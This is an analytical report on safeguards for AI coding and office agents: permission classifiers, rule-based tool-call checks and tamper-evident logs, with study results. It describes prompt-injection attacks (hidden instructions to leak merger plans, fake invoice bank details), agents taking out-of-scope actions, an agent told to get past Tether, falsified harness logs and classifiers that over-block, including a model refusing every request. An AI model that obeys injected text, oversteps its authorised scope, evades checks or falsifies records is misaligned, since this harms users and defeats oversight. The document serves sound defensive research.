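Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with every check bypassed, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent. Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster involving coding agents that year, welcomed the result and asked for more independent confirmation.

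*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of out-of-scope actions across 128 scenarios, compared with Anthropic's 17%. The study's scenarios were deliberately ambiguous about which targets the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable, whereas Anthropic's figure came from actions in real sessions. The paper says the two figures do not conflict.

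*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) repeated the 128 tasks with a more recent version of Claude Code. The classifier approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones (37%). Two rival products, Codex and Qwen Code, approved 93% and 80% of their own agents' out-of-scope actions. When the researchers reran Claude Code's classifier on the same 24 actions, it approved 10 in one run and 16 in another, whereas fixed code would have given the same answer each time.

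Most of these errors came from missing information. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but neither the agent nor the classifier had been given that rule.

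The researchers then added a sentence to each request, stating whose files the agent could change and in which part of the system. On the same recorded actions, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and its wrongful blocks from 42% to 2%. When all three agents redid the tasks with the extra sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Instructions can't block an action, but in these tests, which involved no attacker, they removed most of the need for enforcement. Real users may find such instructions harder to write, because they have to think of the limits themselves, while the researchers took theirs from the answer key.

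A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues replaced Claude Code's usual classifier model with Claude Opus 5.5, misses dropped from 10 to 1. However, Opus 5.5 refused all 197 second-stage requests, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

These results fit Anthropic's account of its misses. A classifier can recognise a dangerous command fairly reliably, which is what the 1,053 testers' commands required. It does far worse when the command is ordinary and the only question is whether the user intended that target.

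### What changed by November 2026

Auto mode became the default for individual and small-team plans on 14 August. By late September it was the default in new versions of Claude Code (Aleinikov, 2026, *Claude Code Modes Compared*), and Anthropic's documentation confirms that this covers every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on individual and team plans.

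Some sessions still start in Manual mode, including those of organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, and scripted runs in newer versions of Claude Code. Nobody is present to answer a prompt in a scripted run, so Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for it in advance.

Since March, the classifier's rules have become looser in some ways and stricter in others. The original rules blocked an agent from sending changes straight to a project's main branch, the shared version that everyone builds on. The November defaults allow this, although the classifier still checks the content for secrets. But the rules now stop the agent from disabling security tests or writing to the transcripts of its own sessions.

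Anthropic has advised throughout that people should review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Users can do this without giving up auto mode by writing a fixed rule that makes Claude Code ask for approval before running chosen commands. Telling the agent "don't deploy until I've checked" is less secure. The classifier treats that instruction as a reason to block, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

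The August experiment casts some doubt on this advice, because people missed most dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Making prompts rare should help, but the 17% figure suggests it won't be enough. Besides the line of code and an "approve" button, a reviewer probably needs a description of what will change, on which system, and whether anyone can reverse it. People reject 39% of plans, which is some reason to think they engage with proposals in that form, though Anthropic has not reported how many dangerous plans they catch.

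## Rule-based checks on tool calls: what they block and what they cost

Rule-based checks are more consistent than a classifier like Claude Code's, but somebody has to write the rules, and the rules can use only facts that software can look up. Research from 2026 measures fairly well what such rules stop and how much ordinary work they obstruct.

The rules come in three strengths. A single-call rule uses only the tool's name and arguments. A history rule also uses what the agent did earlier. A source-tracking rule traces each piece of data to its origin, so that an account number from a stranger's email is trusted less than one from the user. Stronger rules can stop attacks that weaker ones miss, but they often leave more legitimate tasks unfinished. In customer service, however, a few simple rules helped agents finish more tasks.

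### Rules about a single call

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, describe Progent, a research system from 2025, as a set of rules over tool names and arguments that limits an agent to the calls it needs. Companies can write the same kind of rule in general-purpose policy languages such as Cedar, which Amazon developed, or Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent (OPA). An illustrative rule in Cedar looks like this:

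```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_email", resource)
when { context.recipient_domain != "ourfirm.example" };
```

The rule forbids sending email to addresses outside the company, no matter who makes the request. The harness supplies the recipient's domain along with the call. The accounts agent's payment limits work the same way, using an amount instead of a domain.

Rules that check each tool call separately are easy to read and test, but they have a large weakness: the same call always gets the same answer, whatever the agent did before it. An email to an outside law firm may be harmless until the agent has opened the customer database, after which it may leak customer records. A company may therefore want to block outside email only after the agent has read those records. Single-call rules can't do this, so the company would have to forbid either all outside email or all reading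 of customer records.

Microsoft gave a similar example in June 2026. An agent's access token for Slack, a workplace chat service, is fine for posting a meeting summary, but the same token becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

### Rules that use the agent's history

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which checks each proposed action against what happened before it. People write its rules in Datalog, a logic language that began as a way of querying databases. The customer-records rule takes three lines (the names here are illustrative):

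```
SawCustomers(e) :- ReadsCustomerRecords(e).
SawCustomers(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), SawCustomers(earlier).
Deny(a)         :- ExternalSend(a), SawCustomers(a).
```

FORGE stores every message, tool call and result as an event, and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. In the rule, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The first line marks any event that reads customer records. The second marks every later event that depends on a marked one. The third blocks any marked outgoing message. Because of the second line, the rule still works if one agent reads the records and another writes the email from the first agent's summary.

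In one of FORGE's tests, an agent running GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary, but the document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a prompt telling it not to leak anything, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With each of three versions of FORGE's rules, it sent them in none, and it completed a harmless version of the task every time. Five runs is very few. That matters less than usual for fixed rules, which would block the same email every time, but the test doesn't show how well the rules would stop other attacks.

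In a second test, GPT-4.1 agents searched the US Food and Drug Administration's drug label database for side effects. The rules required a supervisor to approve each agent session that used the database. The agents made 40 unapproved lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none in 15 runs with it. All runs reached the right answer in both conditions.

The weak point of FORGE's approach is the phrase "may have influenced". Nobody can tell from outside which parts of what a model has read affected its next action, so everything it has read counts. The rule above therefore also stops an agent that has opened the customer records from emailing the florist.

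*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) is more precise because it labels files as well as the agent. It was designed for coding agents that run shell commands, where the tool name is almost no help because one command can start a script that does anything. Tether therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, watches which files it reads and writes, and holds back its network requests. If the rules permit everything the command did, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

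One of Tether's rules allows an upload only if the file has the label "Public". Suppose the agent uploads a harmless status report, which the rule allows. The agent then copies a confidential list of servers over the report. Tether allows the copy and relabels the report "Sensitive". When the agent repeats the exact same upload command, Tether blocks it.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). An open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and wrongly stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When the researchers gave the auto mode classifier Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.5% of the harmless runs.

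The perfect score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only runs in which Tether could trace every action, and they refined the policy by trying it on benchmark runs. They also estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other depend on the meaning of some content, such as malicious code in a file that the agent may edit. No rule about data flows can catch these cases. A classifier might, so the two kinds of check probably work better together than either alone.

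In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent edited protected files without the user requesting it, and some companies would want to be alerted to those edits anyway. In another 17, the agent read secret or sensitive files, often by accident. An agent that searches every file on a machine for a word also opens the secret files, so Tether has to treat their contents as exposed to the agent.

### Rules that track where data came from

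In the invoice example, a hidden line announced that the supplier's bank details had changed. To stop the resulting payment without a list of known accounts, a rule would have to use the origin of the account number. An illustrative version is:

```
allow pay_invoice(supplier, account, amount)
only if source(account) is the user or the supplier register
```

CaMeL, a 2025 research system, is designed around this idea. It makes a plan from the user's trusted request and treats whatever the agent reads later as data. The text of an invoice can fill in a blank in the plan, such as the amount due. It can't add a step, and it can change where the money goes only if the rules permit that source.

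FORGE can track both history and sources, two methods that overlap. Palumbo and colleagues used it to compare policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. The agent used GPT-4o. Each row below covers five rounds of 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked ones.

| Check | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Attacked tasks completed |
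|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Only tools that a model selects from the user's request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| Source tracking, judged for each action and argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Source tracking, with no consequential action after reading untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The short list of tools stops more than three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but it also prevents the agent from finishing about ten harmless tasks in every hundred. Switching to the milder form of source tracking stops about two more attacks per hundred and prevents the agent from finishing another eleven tasks. The strict form is hard to recommend for general work. Under it, the agent finishes only a third of the tasks, because most office work consists of reading what somebody else wrote and acting on it.

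All four rows include a reminder that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results, which adds almost no overhead. Without the reminder or any other check, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time and the agent finished 79.0% of harmless tasks. The reminder alone cut successful attacks by almost half and helped the agent finish more harmless tasks. It doesn't guarantee protection, but it is probably worth trying before source tracking.

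GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better on their own. Zhang and colleagues tested three models from 2026 without a defence, and attacks succeeded between 3% and 9% of the time. As models improve, a check has fewer attacks left to stop but still blocks just as many legitimate tasks.

### How much work an attack is worth

Zhang and colleagues' system, ActGov, has a second AI model fill in a short form about each tool call, with entries such as whether an argument came from untrusted content. Fixed rules then use the form to determine whether to allow the call. The same form always leads to the same decision, but that decision can be wrong if the model makes a mistake on the form.

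They compared ActGov with Progent and CaMeL on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark in which agents must often learn what to act on from what they read during the task. The results below are for DeepSeek-v4-pro, with the paper's rates converted to counts.

| System | Successful attacks, of 280 | Harmless tasks completed, of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 46 |
| ActGov | 2 | 36 |
| Progent | 4 | 13 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0 |

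CaMeL stopped every attack, but only because it completed no tasks. It fixes its plan in advance, which works poorly when a task's targets only emerge later, so a low score is plausible. But it scored zero with all four models, so Zhang and colleagues' adaptation of CaMeL may also have worked poorly. They ran every system themselves, and the designers of CaMeL or Progent might have achieved better results with their own systems.

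The ranking also depends on the type of task. On AgentDojo, whose tasks are more predictable, DeepSeek-v4-pro finished 81.6% of harmless tasks with Progent and 75.5% with ActGov. Attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time with Progent and 0% with ActGov. Progent's simpler rules were arguably the better choice there.

Whether ActGov's protection on AgentDyn justifies the additional tasks it leaves unfinished depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a company gives its agent 10,000 tasks and 1% of them contain an attack, which is a guess. At the rates measured with DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov would stop about 8 attacks that would otherwise succeed and leave about 1,670 more tasks unfinished, or roughly 210 for each attack stopped. That could be worthwhile if the agent can move large sums of money, but the company would be better off without ActGov if the agent sorts meeting notes.

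How much ActGov reduces task completion varies a good deal by model. The agent using Qwen3.6-flash finished 40 of the 60 harmless tasks with ActGov and 40 without it. Sixty tasks is a small sample, so a company should test a check on its own tasks before trusting either result.

### When a check helps the agent finish

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports a case where safety didn't reduce usefulness, although most of the tests above fit the common assumption that it does. The study used the airline part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles service requests from a simulated customer and follows a written company policy.

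The airline's tools don't enforce that policy. The tool for cancelling a reservation checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the fare rules forbid a cancellation. The agent sees no error and may tell the customer that everything is fine, but the database is now wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures were silent in this way. Retrying doesn't help much, since nothing in the record of the run shows that it failed.

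Reddy and colleagues put four small pieces of code, which they call gates, in front of the tools that change records. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current state of the database, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. The gates make no model calls and change nothing themselves. One gate checks whether a reservation qualifies for cancellation, given its fare, timing, insurance and any flights already taken. Another checks baggage changes against the free allowance, a third blocks changes to the number of passengers, and the last blocks changes to records the agent has not read.

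The agent attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. It succeeded in 74 of 250 attempts without the gates (29.6%) and 105 with them (42.0%). A repeat with three times as many attempts gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Consistency improved even more, with the number of tasks the agent got right on all five attempts rising from 4 to 13.

The gates rejected 132 calls, spread over 83 of the 250 attempts. On the 26 tasks where a gate rejected at least one call, successes rose from 18 to 43 out of 130 attempts. On the other 24 tasks, they rose from 56 to 62 out of 120, which could easily be chance. The gain therefore seems to come from the gates.

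The gates helped most clearly on a task in which the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Across several setups, the agent handled it correctly in 16 of 16 attempts with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. A reminder of the policy would not have helped, because the agent knew the rule but had the facts wrong. The gate helped because it took its facts from the database.

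A rejection stops a bad action but does not tell the agent what a good one would be. On one task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which never succeeded in five attempts. Some rejections were also mistakes. The researchers compared the blocked calls, pooled over several experiments, with the correct solution to each task.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly | Blocked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
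| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Read the record first | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 |

One gate produced nearly all the benefit, and another was wrong 40 times out of 42. Overall, about one block in five was an error. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a slightly larger set of five, the success rate fell only when they removed the cancellation gate and rose when they removed any other. Much of this variation is probably noise, since a set of six gates had an even higher success rate, at 46.0%. Still, a company that adopted all four gates because of the headline figure would have at least one that mostly blocks calls it should allow.

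The gates didn't help where the tools already enforced the rules. In the benchmark's retail shop, the cancellation tool refuses improper requests. Adding gates there lowered the score from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in one gate blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. On a separate function-calling benchmark, a gate never fired in 200 entries. When the tool's code can be changed, it is usually better to put the rule there, where it also applies to human staff and ordinary programs.

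The measured benefit also depends heavily on which tasks are tested. The same gates raised success by 30 percentage points, instead of 12, on eight tasks picked because they were prone to this kind of error. A vendor's demonstration may overstate the benefit if its tasks were picked the same way.

### Do stronger models still need the gates?

GPT-4o-mini is old and small, and better models might make these mistakes too rarely for gates to matter. When Reddy and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, its successes rose from 153 to 179 out of 250 with gates. They call this result suggestive because they did not repeat the test and the plausible range for the gain runs from almost nothing to about 21 percentage points.

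In FORGE, Palumbo and colleagues wrote their own rules for the same benchmark and ran three models on 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each.

| Model | Airline tasks completed, without and with FORGE | Retail tasks completed, without and with FORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5%, 86.0% | 88.4%, 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0%, 77.5% | 82.9%, 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5%, 81.0% | 87.5%, 87.3% |

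Two teams that wrote their rules separately thus found that GPT-5.2 gained at least ten points on the airline tasks and little or nothing on the retail tasks, where the tools have more built-in checks. The benefit depends on the model, though. Gemini did slightly worse with the rules, and the share of airline tasks it got right on all four attempts fell from 76% to 68%.

Some of the improvement may come from the explanation that accompanies a rejection rather than from the block, as Reddy and colleagues acknowledge. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that relies mainly on such explanations. JevAct combines code checks with a model that answers fixed yes-or-no questions, and returns doubtful actions to the agent with feedback. After two rejections, the agent's next attempt runs unchecked, so JevAct can improve the quality of an agent's actions but is not an enforcement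 layer.

Even so, all eight models improved with JevAct on τ²-bench's telecom tasks, and the share of tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 completed in all three runs rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. On the airline tasks, four of six models became more consistent and two became less so. JevAct also gives the agent extra chances to revise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the checks themselves.

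Reddy and colleagues also did not test whether restating the relevant rules in the prompt would have worked as well. In Yang and colleagues' work with Claude Code, adding one sentence about scope removed nearly all the errors. This suggests that restating the rules might work for honest mistakes, though it would not have helped with the lying customer.

Safety rules make an agent less useful when they block steps that legitimate tasks need, as strict source tracking does. A rule improves safety without making the agent less useful when the forbidden action would itself spoil the task, the tool would otherwise carry it out, and the database contains the facts needed to recognise it. Refunds, cancellations and changes to customer accounts often meet all three conditions, while writing, research and open-ended coding mostly don't.

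The result also depends partly on how success is defined. τ²-bench counts a task as complete only if the database ends up as the airline's policy requires, so blocking an improper refund can improve an agent's score even though the customer would have preferred the agent without gates.

### Microsoft's toolkit and the sub-millisecond check

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a product that performs this kind of check. It sits between the agent and its tools and plugs into the extension points of common agent frameworks, so developers don't have to rewrite their agents. It allows each call, denies it or requires approval. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) says that companies can write the rules in Rego, Cedar or YAML, a simple format for settings. The toolkit also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions before the agent reads them, and inspects what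 the tools send back.

The original toolkit judged each call separately, so it couldn't enforce the customer-records rule by itself, though having no memory of earlier calls makes it easy to run many copies at once. According to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, the toolkit also doesn't detect whether the model made up the content of a permitted call.

The Agent Control Specification, added in June 2026, provides a way around the engine's lack of memory. The harness can send a summary of the session with each call, including earlier tool calls and the sensitivity of the data that the agent has read. A rule in Rego can then block outside email after the agent has opened customer records. The engine still stores no history itself, so the rule works only if the harness keeps an accurate history and sends it with every call.

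Where a check sits also matters, because it can evaluate only the actions that pass through it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) showed this with tests that included Microsoft's toolkit.

Microsoft reports that 99% of checks took less than a tenth of a millisecond in its own tests. This is quite plausible, because comparing a few values takes a computer very little work. FORGE's history rules need more computation, but the median delay for an agent was only 0.72 milliseconds with 32 agents running at once.

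The speed of a single check is a poor guide to how much FORGE slows a task. Airline tasks took 70.7 seconds on average with FORGE and 67.1 without it. At 0.72 milliseconds per check, an agent would have to make 5,000 checks in a single task to add those 3.6 seconds. Chance may explain part of the difference, since retail tasks did not slow down at all. The rest probably comes from blocked calls, because the model then has to read the rejection, think again and propose something else, and each of those rounds takes seconds.

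The drug-safety agents show this more clearly. FORGE blocked them 40 times, and after a block the agent asked for approval and tried again. The average run time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. On AgentDojo, the milder form of source tracking raised the median running time by about 6% but the mean by 30%, from 5.93 to 7.70 seconds. Most tasks barely slowed down, but a few took much longer, which a company would miss if it looked only at median times.

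Some designs also do slow work before the rule runs. ActGov needs a model to fill in parts of its form. Tether has to trace everything a command does, which Sistla and colleagues say slowed their experiments. Storing a record of each decision adds more delay, and a call that needs a person's approval may wait for hours. Compared with these delays, a difference between 0.1 and 1 millisecond in how long a rule takes to run is not a reason to choose one product over another.

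### The work of writing the rules

Tether's policy for the two coding benchmarks has 24 rules, plus lists of permitted sites and exempt folders. Sistla and colleagues used a language model to propose rules, tried them on recorded runs, and used proof software to check that the rules still prevented seven kinds of harm, such as secret data leaving the machine. They repeated this until the policy met all seven guarantees and stopped blocking too much harmless work. For comparison, they note that the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a similar system of enforced permissions for Linux.

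The 24 rules also needed settings specific to each task. The researchers used the task's description to set which files were sensitive and which sites the agent could contact. A company would have to supply the same information for its own work, and it is roughly what the users in Yang and colleagues' tests had left out of their requests. Someone still has to decide what an agent may access, but fixed rules then apply that decision to every call that reaches the check.

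The proofs are useful because people are bad at spotting how two dozen rules interact. ActGov uses similar software to search for circumstances in which its rules would permit something they should forbid. In both systems, though, the proof covers the rules and not the facts they rely on. If Tether failed to detect that a command had copied a secret file, a proved rule would still allow the upload. Early versions of Tether had gaps of this sort. An AI agent instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of attempts at first, and in none after the team fixed the gaps it found.

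Language models can draft the rules, with mixed results. For JevAct, Claude Opus 4.6 turned the airline's policy into 86 yes-or-no questions, and an automatic filter dropped 17. JevAct also checks whether agents give up too early, but the team switched this check off for the airline tasks after it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in otherwise successful runs. When Zhang and colleagues had three different models write ActGov's rules without human review, attacks almost never succeeded under any of the three sets. But the agent finished 53% of harmless tasks under the best set and 28% under the worst, a difference that a security test alone would miss.

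Rules also transfer badly to new work. ActGov's rules for AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent finished only 6 of 60 harmless tasks, compared with 36 under rules written for AgentDyn. When the AgentDyn rules were applied to AgentDojo, completion fell from 75.5% to 22.4%. A company that gives its agent a new set of tools should expect to write new rules.

One simple precaution is to run a new rule for a while without letting it block anything, then review what it would have blocked. Such a review would soon have ruled out the airline's baggage gate, since 40 of its 42 blocks were mistakes.

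## Tamper-evident logs for agents: how they work and what they prove

A company needs only an ordinary log to review what a new rule would have blocked. A tamper-evident log helps when outsiders have reason to doubt the company's account. It lets them check that nobody has changed the entries since the recorder wrote them, but not whether the entries were true when written.

### From a plain log to a hash chain

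A plain log is a file with one line per action. Anyone who can edit the file can change a line without leaving a trace. The simplest protection is to restrict access. The harness sends each entry to a separate storage service, where the agent can add entries but only a few administrators can change them. This prevents the agent from hiding past actions by editing the log, but readers still have to trust the administrators.

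A hash chain makes edits detectable, whoever makes them. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same result. In a chain, each hash covers both the new entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_{i−1} || e_i)

Here e_i is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Since each hash depends on the previous one, the latest hash depends on every entry so far.

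A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, starts with a hash of zero. For each payment, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the amount and keeps the last three digits. Suppose the accounts agent makes three payments, and an administrator later changes the second from 4,800 dollars to 480.

| Entry | Amount | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 310 | 310 |
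| 2 | 4,800, changed to 480 | 970 | 650 |
| 3 | 125 | 915 | 675 |

If the administrator changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the second hash gets 650, while the log still contains 970. If the administrator also replaces 970 with 650, the third hash no longer matches. But the administrator can replace that too, which makes the whole chain consistent again. The chain then ends in 675 instead of 915, and only someone who had recorded 915 beforehand would notice.

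(The toy function has another weakness. Changing the payment to 5,800 dollars leaves the second hash at 970, so no check would catch it. SHA-256 exists to rule out that kind of coincidence.)

Removing entries from the end is even easier than editing them. If the administrator deletes the third payment, the first two still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for agents that design DNA, notes that such a log looks exactly like one that never had the deleted entries. The checker therefore needs the latest hash and the number of entries, both from a source the administrator doesn't control.

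### Signatures

A digital signature makes it harder to rebuild the chain. The recorder signs each new hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. Someone who edits the file without the private key can recompute the hashes but can't sign them. The key has to stay out of the agent's reach, on a separate machine or at least in a separate program. Otherwise an agent that rewrote its log could also sign the new version.

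An intruder who takes over the machine that records the log also gets its secret key. In the late 1990s, Schneier and Kelsey described a way to limit the damage in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. After every entry, the machine replaces its key with a hash of that key and erases the old one. An intruder gets the current key but can't work backwards to earlier ones, and so can't forge entries from before the break-in. A trusted machine elsewhere holds the starting key and can recompute all the later ones to check the log.

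Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that their method can't stop an intruder who breaks into the recording machine from controlling new entries or deleting old ones, although the trusted machine will detect the deletions. They added that the method is of interest only when the recording machine lacks a constant, reliable connection to a trusted one, because with such a connection it can send each entry there as it is written. Most companies running agents today have that connection, so copying the log to a machine that another team controls may give them much of the benefit without any cryptography.

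### Proving one entry among a million

To check one entry in a chain, a reader has to recompute every hash from that entry to the end, which is fine for an auditor who receives the whole log but impractical for a customer who wants proof of a single refund.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The recorder hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs by joining each pair and hashing the result, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. In a tree of four entries, the proof for the third is the hash of the fourth and the combined hash of the first two. The customer hashes the third entry, combines that hash with the hash of the fourth, combines the result with the hash of the first two, and checks that the final hash matches the root.

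Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof, and a tree with 20 levels holds 2^20, or 1,048,576, entries. Proving that one entry is among a million therefore takes about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, plus the entry itself. Other customers' refunds appear in the proof only as hashes, so the customer can't read them.

Crosby and Wallach built such a log in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). For a log of 80 million events, their proofs took 3 KB, while a hash chain might have needed 800 MB. Their tree can also prove that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Certificate Transparency put the same idea into wide use. Its public logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and *Right to History* (2026) reports that it now covers billions of them.

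### Why an outsider has to hold the latest hash

The tree and the signature don't help if the log's owner is the suspect. The owner has the entries, the software and the signing key, so they can change the second payment, rebuild everything after it and sign the result. An outsider who sees only the new version will see every check pass.

Anchoring closes this gap by having the owner regularly send the latest hash or root somewhere outside its control, such as to a customer, an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing readable about the entries. If the owner later changes an entry covered by that hash, the recomputed hash won't match the anchored copy.

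An anchor protects only the entries logged before it, so a company that anchors every hour can still rewrite anything logged since the last anchor. It could also show two customers different versions of its log, and they would find out only by comparing hashes. Publishing the hash where everyone can see it solves this second problem.

The choice of outside party to seal a log may affect how a court treats it. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system in which an outside timestamping service seals the log at intervals. If the European Union recognises the service as "qualified", EU law presumes that the sealed checkpoints are intact, and anyone who disputes this has to show otherwise.

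### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines all of these parts in a log for agents and measures what each one adds. The prototype, published in September, records eight things about each action: the call the model proposed, the result of any policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had read, the versions of the software involved, and any other agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because providers may forbid customers from logging it.

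The recorder chains the events, groups every 100 into a Merkle tree and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues then tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, including the last two. In the table below, a fork means showing different people different histories.

| Protection | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
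|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and Merkle tree | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, tree and anchoring | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, where no later hash could reveal the change. The perfect scores follow from the mathematics, so the test mostly confirms that the software works as designed. The test also covers only attackers who leave the stored hashes alone. Only anchoring would catch an attacker who also rebuilt the tree.

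Plain logging took a median of 20.3 microseconds per event, and the full system took 47.6. About one event in a hundred took much longer, around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder was closing a batch and signing its hash. A production system could do that in the background.

Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. The chain and the tree account for only 36 of the extra 240 bytes, and the rest come from the fuller description of each event. That description also made events easier to find. Searching the plain log for the policy check on one destructive command returned 79 matches, of which one was right, while a search by field found the right one immediately. A company could add the same fields to an ordinary log and get this benefit without hashing.

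Anchoring 100,000 events was projected to cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. Fees change, but how often the log is anchored matters more than the exact price. At one event per second, batches of 100 leave the latest 100 seconds of events open to rewriting. Batches of 1,000 cut the cost to a tenth but extend that window to about 17 minutes.

Few companies need the public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for internal audits, and two parties who can agree on a timestamping service or shared log may find that simpler and cheaper. The blockchain is for parties who have not agreed in advance on anyone they both trust.

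### What a valid chain does not prove

A hash chain protects false entries just as well as true ones. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

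Records can also omit events by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends three at once, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the original reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, SWE-agent rejected replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs. The saved records contained no false information, but they didn't show that anything was missing.

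*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that a log alone can't show whether anything is missing from it. Suppose a company states that a person approved every email its agent sent in March. In one version of March, the agent sent two emails, both with approval. In another, it also sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log, signatures and anchored hashes are identical in both versions. Any test that uses only the log must therefore give the same answer for both, and "every email had approval" would be wrong for the second.

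*Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". By Zhao's argument, completeness can only mean that no entry has disappeared since the system recorded it, not that the system recorded everything.

A log alone may not show whether an action was right. It can establish that a person clicked "approve" at 3:40 p.m., but not what the person understood. Even the record of the click may be weak evidence, because the agent's own software often creates it. In a teaching example that Zhao constructed, an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation of an email. The company's policy requires a grant from a separate authorisation server, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such grant, so the email broke the policy, though the user may well have wanted to send it.

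### A second record

Careful reading can't make up for these gaps. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 agent records, then showed people and AI models altered and unaltered copies and asked whether each had been changed. By majority vote of three readers per record, people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones. One of the better models flagged 49% and 5%. The changes were deliberately subtle, so cruder ones would probably be easier to spot, but someone hiding evidence would also try to be subtle.

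Comparing the record with an independent one worked far better. Dai and colleagues placed a separate recorder outside the harness, where it logged all traffic with the model and every program that ran. Software then looked for anything that appeared in only one of the two records. In a test where the researchers fixed the comparison rules in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations. It also flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, each time because SWE-agent had dropped a call.

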